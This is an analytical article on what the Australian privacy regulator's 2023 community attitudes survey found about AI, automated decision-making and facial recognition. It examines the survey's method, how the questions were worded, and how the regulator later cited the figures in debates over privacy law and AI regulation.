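# What the OAIC's 2023 Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey found about AI

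## The survey and how it asked about AI

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information, commissions the Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey (ACAPS) about every three years. In March 2023, the market research company Lonergan Research questioned 1,916 adults online for that year's survey. Most of the questions dealt with data breaches, privacy law, trust in organisations and children's privacy. Fewer dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), automated decision-making (ADM, the use of a computer program to make a decision or do much of the work of making it) and biometric information, such as a facial image or fingerprint that can identify a person. The OAIC and others have since cited the answers to those questions in debates over privacy law and AI policy, so it matters what respondents were shown when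 they answered.

### The regulator, the law and the earlier surveys

The OAIC was established in November 2010 and absorbed an older Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Its main privacy statute is the Privacy Act 1988, which governs how federal agencies and many businesses collect, use, store and disclose personal information, meaning information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify them. According to the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023* (2023), the Act does not apply to businesses with a turnover below $3 million, political parties, media organisations in their journalism, or businesses collecting work-related information about employees. Only 2% of respondents could name the Act, and 67% had heard of a privacy law but did not know its name.

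The surveys are almost as old as the Act. The OAIC's *Community Attitudes to Privacy survey* (2013) lists early rounds in 1990, 1991, 1993 and 1994, then larger studies in 2001, 2004 and 2007. The 2001 study had a wider scope because, as the then commissioner explained in the foreword to Van Souwe, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2017*, the Privacy Act had come to cover the private sector. Further rounds followed in 2013, 2017, 2020 and 2023. (The OAIC calls 2023 the sixth survey since 2001, but those dates make seven.)

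The OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2020* (2020) covered AI in more detail than any earlier round. For the survey, Lonergan asked 1,506 people how far they agreed with six statements about AI. Eighty-four per cent agreed that people have a right to know if AI makes a decision affecting them, and 82% agreed that people should have a right to human review, "even if this costs the organisation money". Two other statements were about explaining the factors behind a decision and having a human responsible for it. The remaining two were about possible benefits: 24% agreed that AI would generally make fairer decisions than humans, and 34% were happy for organisations to use it if that made products cheaper. Lonergan also asked how comfortable people were with AI making decisions about them. Twenty-four per cent were comfortable with a public sector organisation using it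 this way, compared with 13% for the private sector.

The 2023 survey repeated the comfort questions with slightly different wording ("government agencies" and "businesses") and replaced the six statements with a checklist of conditions. Its AI questions didn't cover fairer decisions or lower prices, and it no longer attached a cost to the option of human review.

### March 2023

The 2023 survey ran from 18 to 28 March, during public consultation on reforming the Privacy Act. The Attorney-General had released the Privacy Act Review Report on 16 February, which contained 116 proposals for changing the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Privacy Act Review Report* (2023) records that the consultation stayed open until 31 March and drew about 500 written submissions.

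The OAIC sponsored the survey and also took part in this debate. On the day the Review Report came out, the OAIC (2023) welcomed it and encouraged people to comment. When the survey results appeared on 8 August, the commissioner, Angelene Falk, said in the OAIC's *Data breaches seen as number one privacy concern, survey shows* (2023) that the office would use them in its input to the review. At least one of the relevant questions is older than the proposals, so the OAIC can't have written all of them to suit the proposals. In 2020 Lonergan had already asked about the same five possible rights, including a right to know when an organisation uses personal information in automated decision-making.

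Recent news could have affected the answers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before the survey, and several large data breaches had hit Australian organisations. Almost half of respondents (47%) said an organisation had told them in the past year that a breach involved their data. In 2013 the OAIC had warned that reports about American surveillance programs might have affected some answers, and the same caution seems reasonable here. The 2023 data cannot show how much of people's unease about AI came from chatbots, from breaches or from AI decisions themselves.

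### Who answered which questions

Lonergan and the OAIC wrote the questionnaire together. They tested it in a pilot and used cognitive testing to check whether people understood the questions as intended. One of Lonergan's suppliers then recruited respondents from an online research panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. It set quotas for the number of people from different groups so that respondents would resemble the adult population. The OAIC's report does not list the characteristics used to set the quotas.

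The 86 questions took about half an hour to answer, which is long for an online survey, so Lonergan split them into two rounds. In the first, everyone answered questions about themselves and about privacy in general, and then completed one of four modules. Parents and guardians of children aged 2 to 17 got the one on children's privacy, and everyone else got one of the other three at random. This round took 13 minutes on average. Lonergan then offered people an extra payment to come back and complete the remaining modules, and 82% returned.

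The questions about AI and biometric information were in the three modules for the general population:

| Module | Respondents | What it covered on AI and biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and reasonable | 1,642 | Whether AI-informed decisions with a significant effect are a fair use of personal information; conditions for using AI; comfort with government agencies and businesses using it |
| Legal considerations and biometrics | 1,653 | A right to know about automated decision-making; comfort with uses of biometric information; trust in the organisations that collect it |
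| Privacy breaches | 1,626 | Whether AI or facial recognition is among the biggest privacy risks |

This is why none of the AI percentages is based on all 1,916 respondents. The module sizes can be roughly reproduced from the return rate. About 1,570 people (82%) came back and presumably finished everything that applied to them. The other 345 or so completed only one module. For the parents among them, that was the module on children, so they never reached a question about AI. If 18% of the 1,237 respondents outside the parents' module failed to return, that is about 220 people, split at random between three modules. Adding about 74 people to the 1,570 in each module gives about 1,645, which is close to all three published figures.

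Quoting 1,916 as the base for an AI result therefore overstates it by 263 to 290 people, which makes little difference to precision. Parents could answer the AI questions only if they came back for the second round, while other respondents had a one in three chance of getting any given module in the first round.

Lonergan weighted each of the three modules separately, counting answers from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less, so that the sample matched the population on the chosen characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that those characteristics don't capture.

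Everyone who reached the AI questions had already been thinking about privacy. The general questions included whether government should pass more legislation to protect personal information. The OAIC noticed a related problem elsewhere in the survey, where people who learned from one question that the regulator existed later said they would contact it after a data breach.

### How precise the figures are

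The OAIC gave no margin of error for 2023. The standard formula for a percentage, at the usual 95% level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number who faced the question. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 1,642 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,642), or about 2.4 percentage points either way. For an answer that 15% of people gave, it falls to 1.7 points. With all 1,916 respondents the maximum would have been 2.2.

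Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The whole sample included 563 people aged 18 to 34, which implies a margin of up to about 4 points for that age group, even before anyone dropped out between rounds. Weighting usually widens margins too. In 2013 the OAIC reported that its 1,000 weighted interviews were as statistically precise as 891 unweighted ones. If weighting reduced the effective sample size by the same proportion in 2023, the 2.4-point margin would become about 2.6 points, but the published information isn't enough to tell whether it did.

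The 2.4-point margin of error assumes random selection. If researchers repeatedly drew random samples of this size from the whole adult population, about 95 in 100 would land within that margin of the true figure. This requires selecting people so that every adult has a known chance of being chosen, and the 2023 report describes no such step. Respondents had joined a panel, and the supplier admitted enough of them to fill its quotas. They were randomly assigned to modules, but this only determined which questions they saw first. The margin therefore doesn't account for any difference in views on AI between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

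The earlier surveys give some reason to take that possibility seriously. In 2013 interviewers telephoned people, mainly on randomly generated numbers, and the OAIC could state an error range of 2–3%. In 2017 the researchers combined telephone interviews with an online panel. Van Souwe and colleagues noted that people registered for online surveys give different types of response, and they marked where paid panellists had affected the trends. In 2020 all respondents answered online, but Lonergan recruited 39% of them by telephone. The OAIC said it wanted to include people outside paid panels. The 2023 survey relied on a panel alone. For the 2026 survey the OAIC switched to a probability-based panel, whose members the research company recruits by random selection (OAIC, 2026).

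The 2023 figures may understate discomfort with AI, because people who take paid surveys online are probably more at ease with technology than average. Nobody has tested this on the 2023 sample, and quotas and weights may have removed part of the difference. The OAIC calls the sample "nationally representative", which is best read as a claim about its demographic make-up.

### What respondents read about AI

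The glossary of the 2023 report reproduces the explanation of AI that respondents saw. They read that many organisations now use "artificial intelligence or automated decision-making processes" to make decisions about them, and that these processes may rely on their personal information. The examples were helping to diagnose illnesses, generate a credit score, and make hiring decisions for employers and recruiters.

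This describes a use rather than a technology, and the word "or" affects how the answers can be interpreted. A lender can calculate a credit score with a fixed formula that involves no machine learning (software that finds patterns in data by itself). Someone who disliked that practice could reasonably have said they were uncomfortable with AI. The answers therefore don't separate feelings about AI from feelings about computerised decisions in general. This may not matter much for privacy law, because a person refused a loan has similar complaints in both cases, but it is a bigger problem for anyone using the figures as evidence about AI in particular.

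All three examples were also serious. A person thinking about a diagnosis or a job application will probably want more safeguards than a person thinking about a spam filter or a film recommendation. But the questions that followed did concern serious matters. One asked which conditions were essential before an organisation used AI "to make a decision that might affect you". Two others asked how comfortable respondents were with government agencies and with businesses using AI to make decisions about them based on their personal information.

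The explanation did not mention chatbots, image generators or the use of personal information to train AI models. The closest the survey came to asking about training was a question on whether it was fair and reasonable to scrape personal information (collect it automatically and in bulk) from online platforms. AI developers do this to gather training data, but the question did not mention that purpose. The main AI questions therefore covered what people thought about organisations using AI or automated systems to make decisions about them, but not whether people wanted to use ChatGPT, what they thought of its makers, or whether they would let a company train a model on their photographs.

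Some questions in the other modules gave people different cues. The question about a right to know about automated decision-making used the example of information about a person's race determining what they see in a social media feed, which is a long way from a medical diagnosis. The biometrics questions came with their own list, running from fingerprints and facial images to DNA and the way a person walks. They covered three kinds of use:

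- one-to-one matching, which compares someone's biometric information with their own stored record to confirm who they are
- one-to-many matching, which compares it with a database of many people to find out who they are
- biometric analysis, which infers traits such as age, mood or likely behaviour

Of the three headings, only biometric analysis mentioned AI. Facial recognition fits under all three, but respondents were judging "biometric information" as a whole, not just faces.

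The question about privacy risks gave the least guidance. "Artificial intelligence using my personal information" appeared in a long list of possible risks, without an example. Because the modules came in different orders, some people may well have seen the list before reading any explanation of AI. A person who ticked that risk could have been thinking of ChatGPT, a credit score or nothing very specific.

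## What Australians said about AI and facial recognition in 2023

### Comfort with decisions made by AI

Most respondents were uncomfortable with AI making decisions about them. Lonergan asked 1,642 people how comfortable they were with government agencies, and then with businesses, using AI to make such decisions with their personal information. The OAIC published these answers:

| | Government agencies | Businesses |
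|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable | 4% | 3% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 17% | 12% |
| Neither | 23% | 21% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 29% | 31% |
| Very uncomfortable | 25% | 30% |
| Don't know | 3% | 2% |

In total, 54% were uncomfortable with government agencies doing this and 61% with businesses doing it. The OAIC reports that 20% were comfortable with agencies doing it (the rounded figures add up to 21%) and 15% with businesses. More than a fifth gave neither answer in each case.

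The 61% figure is the only AI result in *Privacy attitudes and experiences in Australia*, the OAIC's infographic of the main findings, and it matches the table. The infographic gives 1,916 as the number of people surveyed, though only 1,642 answered this question. It also leaves out the lower figure for government agencies.

Women and older people were more likely to be uncomfortable:

| Uncomfortable with AI decisions by | Men | Women | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
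|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 48% | 60% | 43% | 56% | 62% |
| Businesses | 57% | 66% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The OAIC did not publish what share of each age group was comfortable. Many of the younger people who weren't uncomfortable may have had no strong view.

Distrust of government probably explains little of the discomfort with agencies using AI to make decisions. In the same module, 67% rated federal agencies as trustworthy in how they protect and use personal information. People aged 55 and over trusted federal agencies more than average, yet they were the most uncomfortable with agencies using AI in this way. Forty-four per cent of respondents were comfortable with government using their information for research or to develop services and policy, more than double the share who were comfortable with AI decisions. People may have objected to a machine making the decision,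 but the higher stakes could also account for the difference, because research and policy work doesn't usually decide anything about a particular person. Lonergan did not ask how people felt about human officials making the same decisions with the same information, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Being uncomfortable with something is also different from wanting to forbid it.

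### Fairness and the right to know

The survey also asked the same 1,642 people whether each of eight practices was fair and reasonable. One was using personal information in AI-informed decisions that significantly affect a person. Seventy per cent said this was not fair and reasonable, 19% said it was, and 10% didn't know.

This is a large majority, but most respondents objected to every practice on the list. Eighty-nine per cent objected to tracking, profiling and targeting advertising to children, and 87% to the sale of personal information. Only targeted advertising to adults based on information that isn't sensitive drew fewer objections (69%) than AI decisions. AI decisions also drew the most "don't know" answers, perhaps because the description is so broad. A significant effect can be good or bad, and respondents had to judge the practice without knowing what safeguards would apply.

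On the same list, 81% rejected "the scraping of personal information from online platforms", 12% accepted it and 6% didn't know. Since the question did not mention AI training, some of the 81% may have been thinking of scammers or marketing companies.

In a different module, Lonergan asked 1,653 people whether they should have each of five rights under the Privacy Act. One was a right to know when an organisation uses their personal information in automated decision-making that could affect them. Eighty-nine per cent said yes to this right, 5% said no and 6% didn't know. Support for three of the other four rights was between 89% and 93%, while 79% supported a right to ask a government agency to delete personal information.

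People usually support a right when the question mentions no drawback. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq in 2003, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The Australian figure may be less sensitive to the mention of a drawback. In 2020, 82% agreed with a right to human review of AI decisions even at a cost to the organisation, though respondents would not have borne that cost themselves.

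The 89% figure also doesn't show how organisations should tell people. A later law requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Lonergan asked what privacy policies should contain, but none of the 11 options concerned such decisions. Only 21% of respondents said they always or often read privacy policies before providing their information.

### The 96% who wanted conditions

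When the OAIC released the survey, it announced that 96% of Australians wanted conditions in place before AI made decisions that might affect them. Lonergan had not asked people whether they wanted conditions. It asked 1,642 people which conditions they considered "essential" before an organisation used AI for such a decision, and told them to select all that applied:

| Condition | Share who ticked it |
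|---|---|
| A right to have a human review the decision | 73% |
| Being told that AI is being used | 71% |
| Strict privacy rules for the organisation using AI | 69% |
| A right to request information about how AI decisions are made | 68% |
| Being able to challenge the decision | 64% |
| A clear explanation of how the AI makes decisions | 59% |
| Testing the AI for bias and discrimination | 57% |
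| Validation of the AI's accuracy by a third party | 56% |
| No conditions are necessary | 4% |

The 96% includes everyone who ticked at least one of the eight conditions, and excludes only the 4% who ticked the last box. The OAIC's summary follows the figure with "such as the right to have a human review the decision", which could be misread to mean that 96% wanted human review, when 73% did.

The percentages for the eight conditions add up to 517, so the average respondent ticked about 5.2 of them. This average is better evidence of demand for safeguards than the 96%, which includes anyone who ticked even one condition.

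Respondents could not answer that AI should not make such decisions at all, so the 96% who ticked at least one condition probably include people who want no AI decisions. Seventy per cent of the same respondents called the use of personal information in significant AI decisions unfair. At most 4 points of that 70% can have come from people who wanted no conditions, so at least 66% of all respondents called the practice unfair and also ticked a condition for it. Some of them may have thought that safeguards would make it acceptable. Others may have opposed it regardless and ticked the protections they would want if it went ahead. By the same arithmetic, at least 16% of respondents were comfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions about them and still ticked a condition.

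Offering a list also affects how many people choose each item. The Pew Research Center found that after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when it was on a list, but only 35% named it when answering in their own words. It seems unlikely that 56% of Australians would have suggested third-party validation without a list.

People also often stop ticking before they have considered every item, which has the opposite effect. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, ran 16 comparisons with students at Washington State University. On average, students chose 4.1 items when they ticked boxes on a list and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each item. Those who answered yes or no also took about two and a half times as long, which suggests they thought harder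 about each item. Smyth and colleagues point out that a person may leave a box blank because the item doesn't apply, because they are undecided or because they overlooked it. So the 44% who did not tick third-party validation were not necessarily against it.

The Australian survey roughly illustrates the same effect. Seventy-one per cent ticked "I am told that AI is being used" as essential, whereas 89% said people should have a right to know about automated decisions. Calling something essential is a stronger claim than saying people should have it, but the difference in question format probably also accounts for part of the gap.

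It could also explain an apparent fall since 2020, when more than 80% agreed with statements about a right to know and a right to human review. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists as a known problem that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their views. The lower 2023 figures are therefore poor evidence that people had come to care less about these rights.

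It is less clear how far the ranking of the eight conditions can be trusted. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) randomly assigned 4,581 US adults to either a tick-list or yes-or-no questions about bad experiences, such as losing a job. The yes-or-no format produced figures 8 points higher on average but almost the same ranking. Rankings of attitudes may be less stable. In an earlier experiment on personal traits, 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, while 78% said yes when asked about it separately, and its rank changed from fourth to second. People also tended to tick whichever trait came first. The OAIC does not say whether the order of the conditions varied between respondents.

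I therefore don't put much weight on human review's two-point lead over being told. The 17-point gap between the top and bottom of the list is more convincing. The conditions near the top are mostly things a person could know or do about their own case, and the bottom two are technical checks on the system. People may value the conditions near the top more, or just find them easier to understand. Women, people aged 55 and over, and people with household incomes under $40,000 were more likely to want additional conditions, but they ranked the eight in the same order as everyone else.

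### AI and facial recognition as privacy risks

People were concerned about AI decisions, but AI was not near the top of their privacy worries. Lonergan gave 1,626 people a list of 16 risks and asked which were the biggest they faced "today". Forty-three per cent ticked "Artificial intelligence using my personal information", which came tenth. Data breaches came first with 74%, followed by scammers with 71%. When people had to choose the single biggest risk, 4% chose AI, 27% chose data breaches and 22% chose scammers.

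These figures are consistent if many people saw AI as one risk among several. Respondents ticked about seven risks each on average, so a single tick did not mean much by itself. The word "today" also made people more likely to tick risks they had already experienced, and almost half had recently heard that their data was involved in a breach. Some of the other risks also overlap with AI. For example, 44% ticked profiling, and an organisation might use AI to profile its customers.

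Facial recognition technology ranked thirteenth among privacy risks, chosen by 27% of respondents, and 2% called it the single biggest risk. This was the only question in the survey that mentioned facial recognition.

### Biometric information

The OAIC's guide for organisations, *Facial recognition technology*, explains that the software extracts a face's distinctive features from a digital image into a template, then compares this with one or more stored templates. Lonergan asked 1,653 people how comfortable they were with 19 uses of the technology, covering one-to-one matching, one-to-many matching and biometric analysis. Some of the "uncomfortable" figures below are sums of rounded percentages, so they may be a percentage point out.

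| Use | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| **One-to-one matching** | | |
| Passport control at an airport | 67% | 17% |
| Everyday banking | 56% | 27% |
| Accessing a government service | 56% | 24% |
| Getting on a domestic flight | 55% | 25% |
| Using personal devices | 55% | 24% |
| Entering a place of work or study | 45% | 31% |
| Verifying age online | 42% | 34% |
| Accessing a service from a business | 36% | 37% |
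| Entering an entertainment venue | 33% | 44% |
| **One-to-many matching** | | |
| Police, for public safety | 60% | 21% |
| Licensed venues excluding patrons for past behaviour | 46% | 31% |
| Gambling venues identifying people who have excluded themselves | 45% | 31% |
| Shops excluding customers for past behaviour | 40% | 37% |
| Shops recognising customers to recommend products | 19% | 60% |
| Shopping centres targeting advertisements | 17% | 63% |
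| **Biometric analysis** | | |
| Determining health or disease status | 45% | 34% |
| Estimating age, sex, gender or ethnicity | 36% | 38% |
| Identifying behaviour that may predict actions | 29% | 44% |
| Identifying feelings or emotional state | 27% | 51% |

The OAIC concluded that people were generally more comfortable with one-to-one matching than with the other two kinds. On average, 49% were comfortable with the nine one-to-one uses, compared with about 38% for the six one-to-many uses. But these averages depend on which uses Lonergan chose to list. More people were comfortable with police using one-to-many matching than with any one-to-one use except passport control. More were comfortable with licensed venues scanning people to keep out troublemakers (46%) than with confirming their own identity to enter an entertainment venue (33%), though the first searches a database and the second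 only checks one person's record. Who uses the technology, and for what, seems to matter more than the kind of matching. Among the one-to-many uses, comfort ranged from 60% for police to 17% for targeted advertising.

Before answering questions about one-to-many matching, respondents read that it sometimes involves collecting biometric information from everyone who enters a space. Not knowing that it might affect bystanders therefore can't explain support for police use. But respondents read nothing about false matches or how long the data would be kept, and few people would oppose "public safety" as a purpose.

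Australians were split on whether they were comfortable with shops excluding customers for past behaviour, the survey question closest to the facial recognition cases later brought against retailers. More were comfortable than uncomfortable, but the 3-point gap is too small to mean much, since random sampling alone could produce a gap of about 4 points. Another 21% were neutral, so neither side had a majority.

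The OAIC wrote that the majority of Australians "are not comfortable" with biometric analysis. That holds for all four uses only if it includes people who were neutral or didn't know. Analyzing emotions was the only use that a majority (51%) said they were uncomfortable with, and more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with analyzing health. The health question did not specify whether a doctor or an insurer would do the analysis. The question about estimating traits combined age with sex, gender and ethnicity, so people could not accept age estimation while rejecting ethnicity estimation.

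People trusted public bodies with biometric information much more than they trusted businesses. Of the 1,653 respondents, 69% considered border security trustworthy to collect and use it, compared with 65% for state and federal police, 57% for government agencies and 24% for businesses. People were also much more comfortable with one-to-one matching to access a government service (56%) than a service from a business (36%). The equivalent gap for AI decisions was only 5 percentage points. People seem to have extended much of their trust in government to identity checks, but little of it to automated decisions.

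The age pattern also differed. People aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to trust government agencies with biometric information (66% against 55%), and those aged 55 and over were more comfortable with police matching (66% against 56%). But people under 35 were more comfortable with biometric analysis of health (56% against 41%) and behaviour (36% against 26%), and more likely to trust businesses with biometric information (30% against 21%). Older people's discomfort with AI decisions therefore did not reflect a general dislike of new technology.

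Naming a purpose may have made a large difference to these answers. In another module, Lonergan asked 1,642 people what information was fair and reasonable to give various organisations when using their services. Only 15% ticked biometric information for financial institutions, although 56% were comfortable using it to confirm their identity for everyday banking. The checklist format may have lowered the 15% figure. People may also not think that unlocking a banking app with a fingerprint gives the bank their biometric information.

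## How the OAIC and others used the findings

The OAIC used the findings as soon as it published them. In its release of 8 August 2023, Falk described good privacy practice as "a precondition for the success of innovations that rely on personal information". The office has since made much the same argument about AI, saying that people won't accept it unless they trust it and that stronger privacy law would help them trust it. The survey supports the first claim reasonably well but didn't test the second. Lonergan asked which conditions were essential before an organisation used AI to make decisions, but didn't ask whether people would feel comfortable once those conditions were in place.

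### Regulating AI through privacy law

Ten days after the survey's release, the OAIC (2023) responded to a government discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. It cited the findings that 43% of respondents saw AI using their personal information as one of their biggest privacy risks, 54% were uncomfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions, 61% were uncomfortable with businesses doing so, and 69% considered strict privacy rules essential. All four figures match the published results.

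The OAIC used the findings to argue that the government should strengthen existing laws before considering a separate regime for AI. It said the Department of Industry, Science and Resources should use the Privacy Act to fill any gaps it found in privacy regulation. The reform it stressed most was a proposed duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. As an example of a possible breach, it described a bank that uses an AI model to infer new facts about a loan applicant and then uses those facts in its decision, which the applicant never expected.

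The 69% figure shows demand for strict privacy rules, but not for putting them in the Privacy Act, since a separate AI law could also contain them. The OAIC also left out a figure that was more relevant to its fairness proposal. In the survey, 70% of respondents said that using personal information in significant AI decisions was not fair and reasonable.

In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, covering areas such as testing, transparency and human oversight, and set out three options for putting them into law. Option 1 would add them to existing laws one by one, Option 2 would create a common framework for existing regulators to apply, and Option 3 would create an AI Act and a new regulator.

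In its October 2024 submission, *DISR Proposals Paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the OAIC supported Option 2. It argued that Option 1 would leave gaps, while a new regulator would duplicate existing ones and confuse people about where to complain. The OAIC called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI". The only survey figure in the submission was the 43%, which the OAIC cited as evidence of "significant community concern".

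That description omits that AI ranked only tenth on the list of risks. The figure doesn't support any of the three options over the others, because Lonergan didn't ask who should regulate AI. A supporter of a new regulator could have quoted it too. The OAIC also had an interest in the choice, since Option 2 would have given it a larger role than Option 3.

By March 2026 the government had settled on an approach closer to the OAIC's. In its response to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Australian Government (2026) said its regulation of AI would continue to build on existing laws, including privacy law. It was setting up an AI Safety Institute with funding of $29.8 million over four years, but the institute would not be a regulator. Work on a "modernised and clear" Privacy Act was still under way.

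Others had also argued for using existing regulators, so the survey should not be credited with this outcome. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the Senate committee's November 2024 report, records these arguments. The Actuaries Institute, for example, wanted each relevant regulator to issue guidance on AI because this would be quicker than changing the law. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a national AI Commissioner.

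The OAIC has also used a figure that wasn't about AI. Its blog post *Getting AI right benefits businesses, productivity and the community* cited the consumer regulator's finding that 83% of Australians think companies should seek consent before training AI models on their data. The OAIC said this reinforced its own finding that 84% want more control over their personal information. The two findings are compatible, but the 84% were answering a general question about the collection and use of their information, so their answers don't show what they thought of AI training.

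### The 89% figure and the 2024 Act

Of the survey's AI findings, the 89% support for a right to know about automated decisions is the most closely connected to a change in the law. The OAIC now cites the figure in support of that law, although the law's main idea is older than the survey.

The Privacy Act Review Report contained three proposals on automated decision-making. The first would have privacy policies describe the personal information used in substantially automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The second would add examples of such decisions to the Act. The third, Proposal 19.3, would give people a right to request meaningful information about how these decisions are made. The Attorney-General released the report a month before Lonergan began its fieldwork, so the survey can't have inspired the proposals.

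The survey could still have helped to keep the three proposals from being dropped after the government agreed to them in September 2023, about seven weeks after the OAIC published the survey. But the office didn't use the 89% figure in its August 2023 submission on AI or its October 2024 submission on the guardrails. The most obvious opportunity was *Inquiry into the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, the OAIC's submission on the Bill that contained the ADM provisions. There the office cited the survey only on children's privacy, including the 94% of parents who were concerned about their child's personal information. It recommended passing the Bill and did not discuss automated decisions.

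Parliament passed the Bill on 29 November 2024. The Act includes the requirement for privacy policies but not the right to request information (Proposal 19.3). Most respondents had called such a right essential, but public support doesn't seem to have decided which proposals went ahead. The Senate committee on AI had also singled out Proposal 19.3 as particularly important that month, based on submissions and hearings.

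### What organisations have to disclose

The ADM transparency obligation begins on 10 December 2026. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper published on 18 May, it applies when all three of these conditions hold:

- an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it
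- the decision "could reasonably be expected to significantly affect the rights or interests" of a person
- the program uses personal information about that person

The organisation's privacy policy must then set out the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial and direct part. This applies whether a decision helps or harms the person.

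"Computer program" covers simple rules as well as machine learning, which fits the survey's broad explanation of AI and ADM. It is harder to say how much a program has to contribute when a person makes the final decision. The OAIC gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The obligation applies if staff rely heavily on the score to decide whom to help first, but not if the formula only calculates a caller's age from their date of birth.

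A lender that uses a program to refuse loans would therefore have to describe this kind of decision in its privacy policy, along with the kinds of information involved. It would not have to tell a rejected applicant that a program had made the decision, or explain why. The OAIC itself calls the obligation "less onerous" than a Western Australian rule that started on 1 July 2026. Both fall within the range of safeguards that respondents had considered in 2023:

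| Safeguard | Called it essential in 2023 | Federal obligation | Western Australian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | 71% | In the privacy policy only | Individual notice |
| Information on request | 68% | No | Yes |
| Human review | 73% | No | People can request human intervention |

The federal obligation also gives people no right to contest an automated decision, although 64% of respondents said being able to challenge one was essential. This gap matters less for government decisions, which people can already challenge through tribunals, courts and the Ombudsman. Customers of private businesses have fewer options, though discrimination law and some industry codes may help. The OAIC argues that people who know about an automated decision are better placed to use existing remedies.

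That depends on someone reading the privacy policy, and only 21% of respondents said they always or often did so before providing personal information. A policy is therefore a poor way to tell a particular person about a decision that affects them, though it can still help people who never open it, because journalists, advocacy groups and the regulator can read it and raise problems.

### How the OAIC now uses the 89%

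In the issues paper, the OAIC cites the 89% as support for a right to know about any use of personal information in ADM that could affect people. This accurately reflects the survey question, but the figure has two weaknesses as support for the obligation.

Respondents supported a right to know about any automated decision that could affect them, but the obligation in the new law covers only significant effects. Their example was a social media feed that depended on a person's race. Under the new law, targeted content may count if it leads to different prices for important goods or services, or limits access to jobs, but an ordinary feed probably would not. In May 2026, the OAIC was still unsure about a similar case, in which a fictional job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men. It asked for views on the case, including whether not showing the advertisement to a woman is a "decision"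 at all.

The second weakness is that a right to know *when* an organisation uses your information sounds more like a right to individual notice than a right to a general statement in a policy. The 89% figure therefore supports the Western Australian rule, or Proposal 19.3, at least as well as it supports the federal obligation.

Alongside that figure, the issues paper reports that 86% "believe government should publicly report on any technology used to inform decision making". The OAIC attributes both figures to its own research without naming a study, so readers could easily assume that they come from the same survey. The 86% appears to come from a 2025 study about freedom of information decisions, in which government agencies decide whether to release documents. If so, it is weak evidence about automated decisions on loans, jobs or benefits, and it doesn't concern private businesses, which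 the obligation also covers.

The OAIC planned to publish guidance on the obligation by September 2026. Disability groups responding to the issues paper wanted much more than a change to privacy policies. In *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making*, Wallace (2026) recommended on behalf of People with Disability Australia and two other groups that no organisation use AI or ADM to make decisions without a human in the loop. The groups also wanted organisations to offer accessible appeals and check whether people understood the explanations they received.

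They based their case on experience rather than opinion polling. In aged care, for instance, an algorithm sets a person's funding and priority from an assessor's answers, and the assessor can't overrule it. Around 1,000 people had asked for a review. The survey can't show what can go wrong in such cases, but it does show that the wish for human review extends well beyond the people already affected.

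### Government's own use of automated decisions

The OAIC made more direct use of the survey in a separate debate about automated decision-making in government. After a royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, the government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It consulted on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025.

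The OAIC's *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* cited the 89% figure and added that "only 21%" were comfortable with AI decisions by government agencies. The survey report gives 20%, a trivial difference, but the paper also left out neutral respondents, which makes the result look more negative than it was.

The submission's 12 recommendations included a duty for agencies to publish when and how they use ADM, a meaningful explanation on request, and a public register of systems. The first two are close to what respondents wanted. Lonergan didn't ask about registers, but the OAIC gave other reasons for having one, such as helping agencies learn from each other and making harm easier to identify.

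In an OAIC speech soon afterwards, *Artificial Intelligence Law and Society Conference*, the speaker again called for a register and for agencies to report AI harms to regulators. The speaker cited the "1 in 5" who were comfortable with government AI decisions and repeated the 96% headline figure from the original release.

The OAIC's own review of government websites, conducted in October 2025, provides better evidence for a publication duty. Freedom of information law already required agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. The office looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to use automated decision-making (ADM). Going by its percentages, four disclosed their use of ADM in that information, two probably used it without disclosing it there, and public sources didn't show whether the other 17 used it. Some of the 17 may not have used ADM, but the result still suggests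 that a general duty to publish isn't enough unless agencies know exactly what to disclose.

The government has been slow to act on the wider framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that officials spoke to 46 stakeholders during the consultation. In a 2026 submission to the OAIC, the department still described the framework as under consideration.

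### Facial recognition

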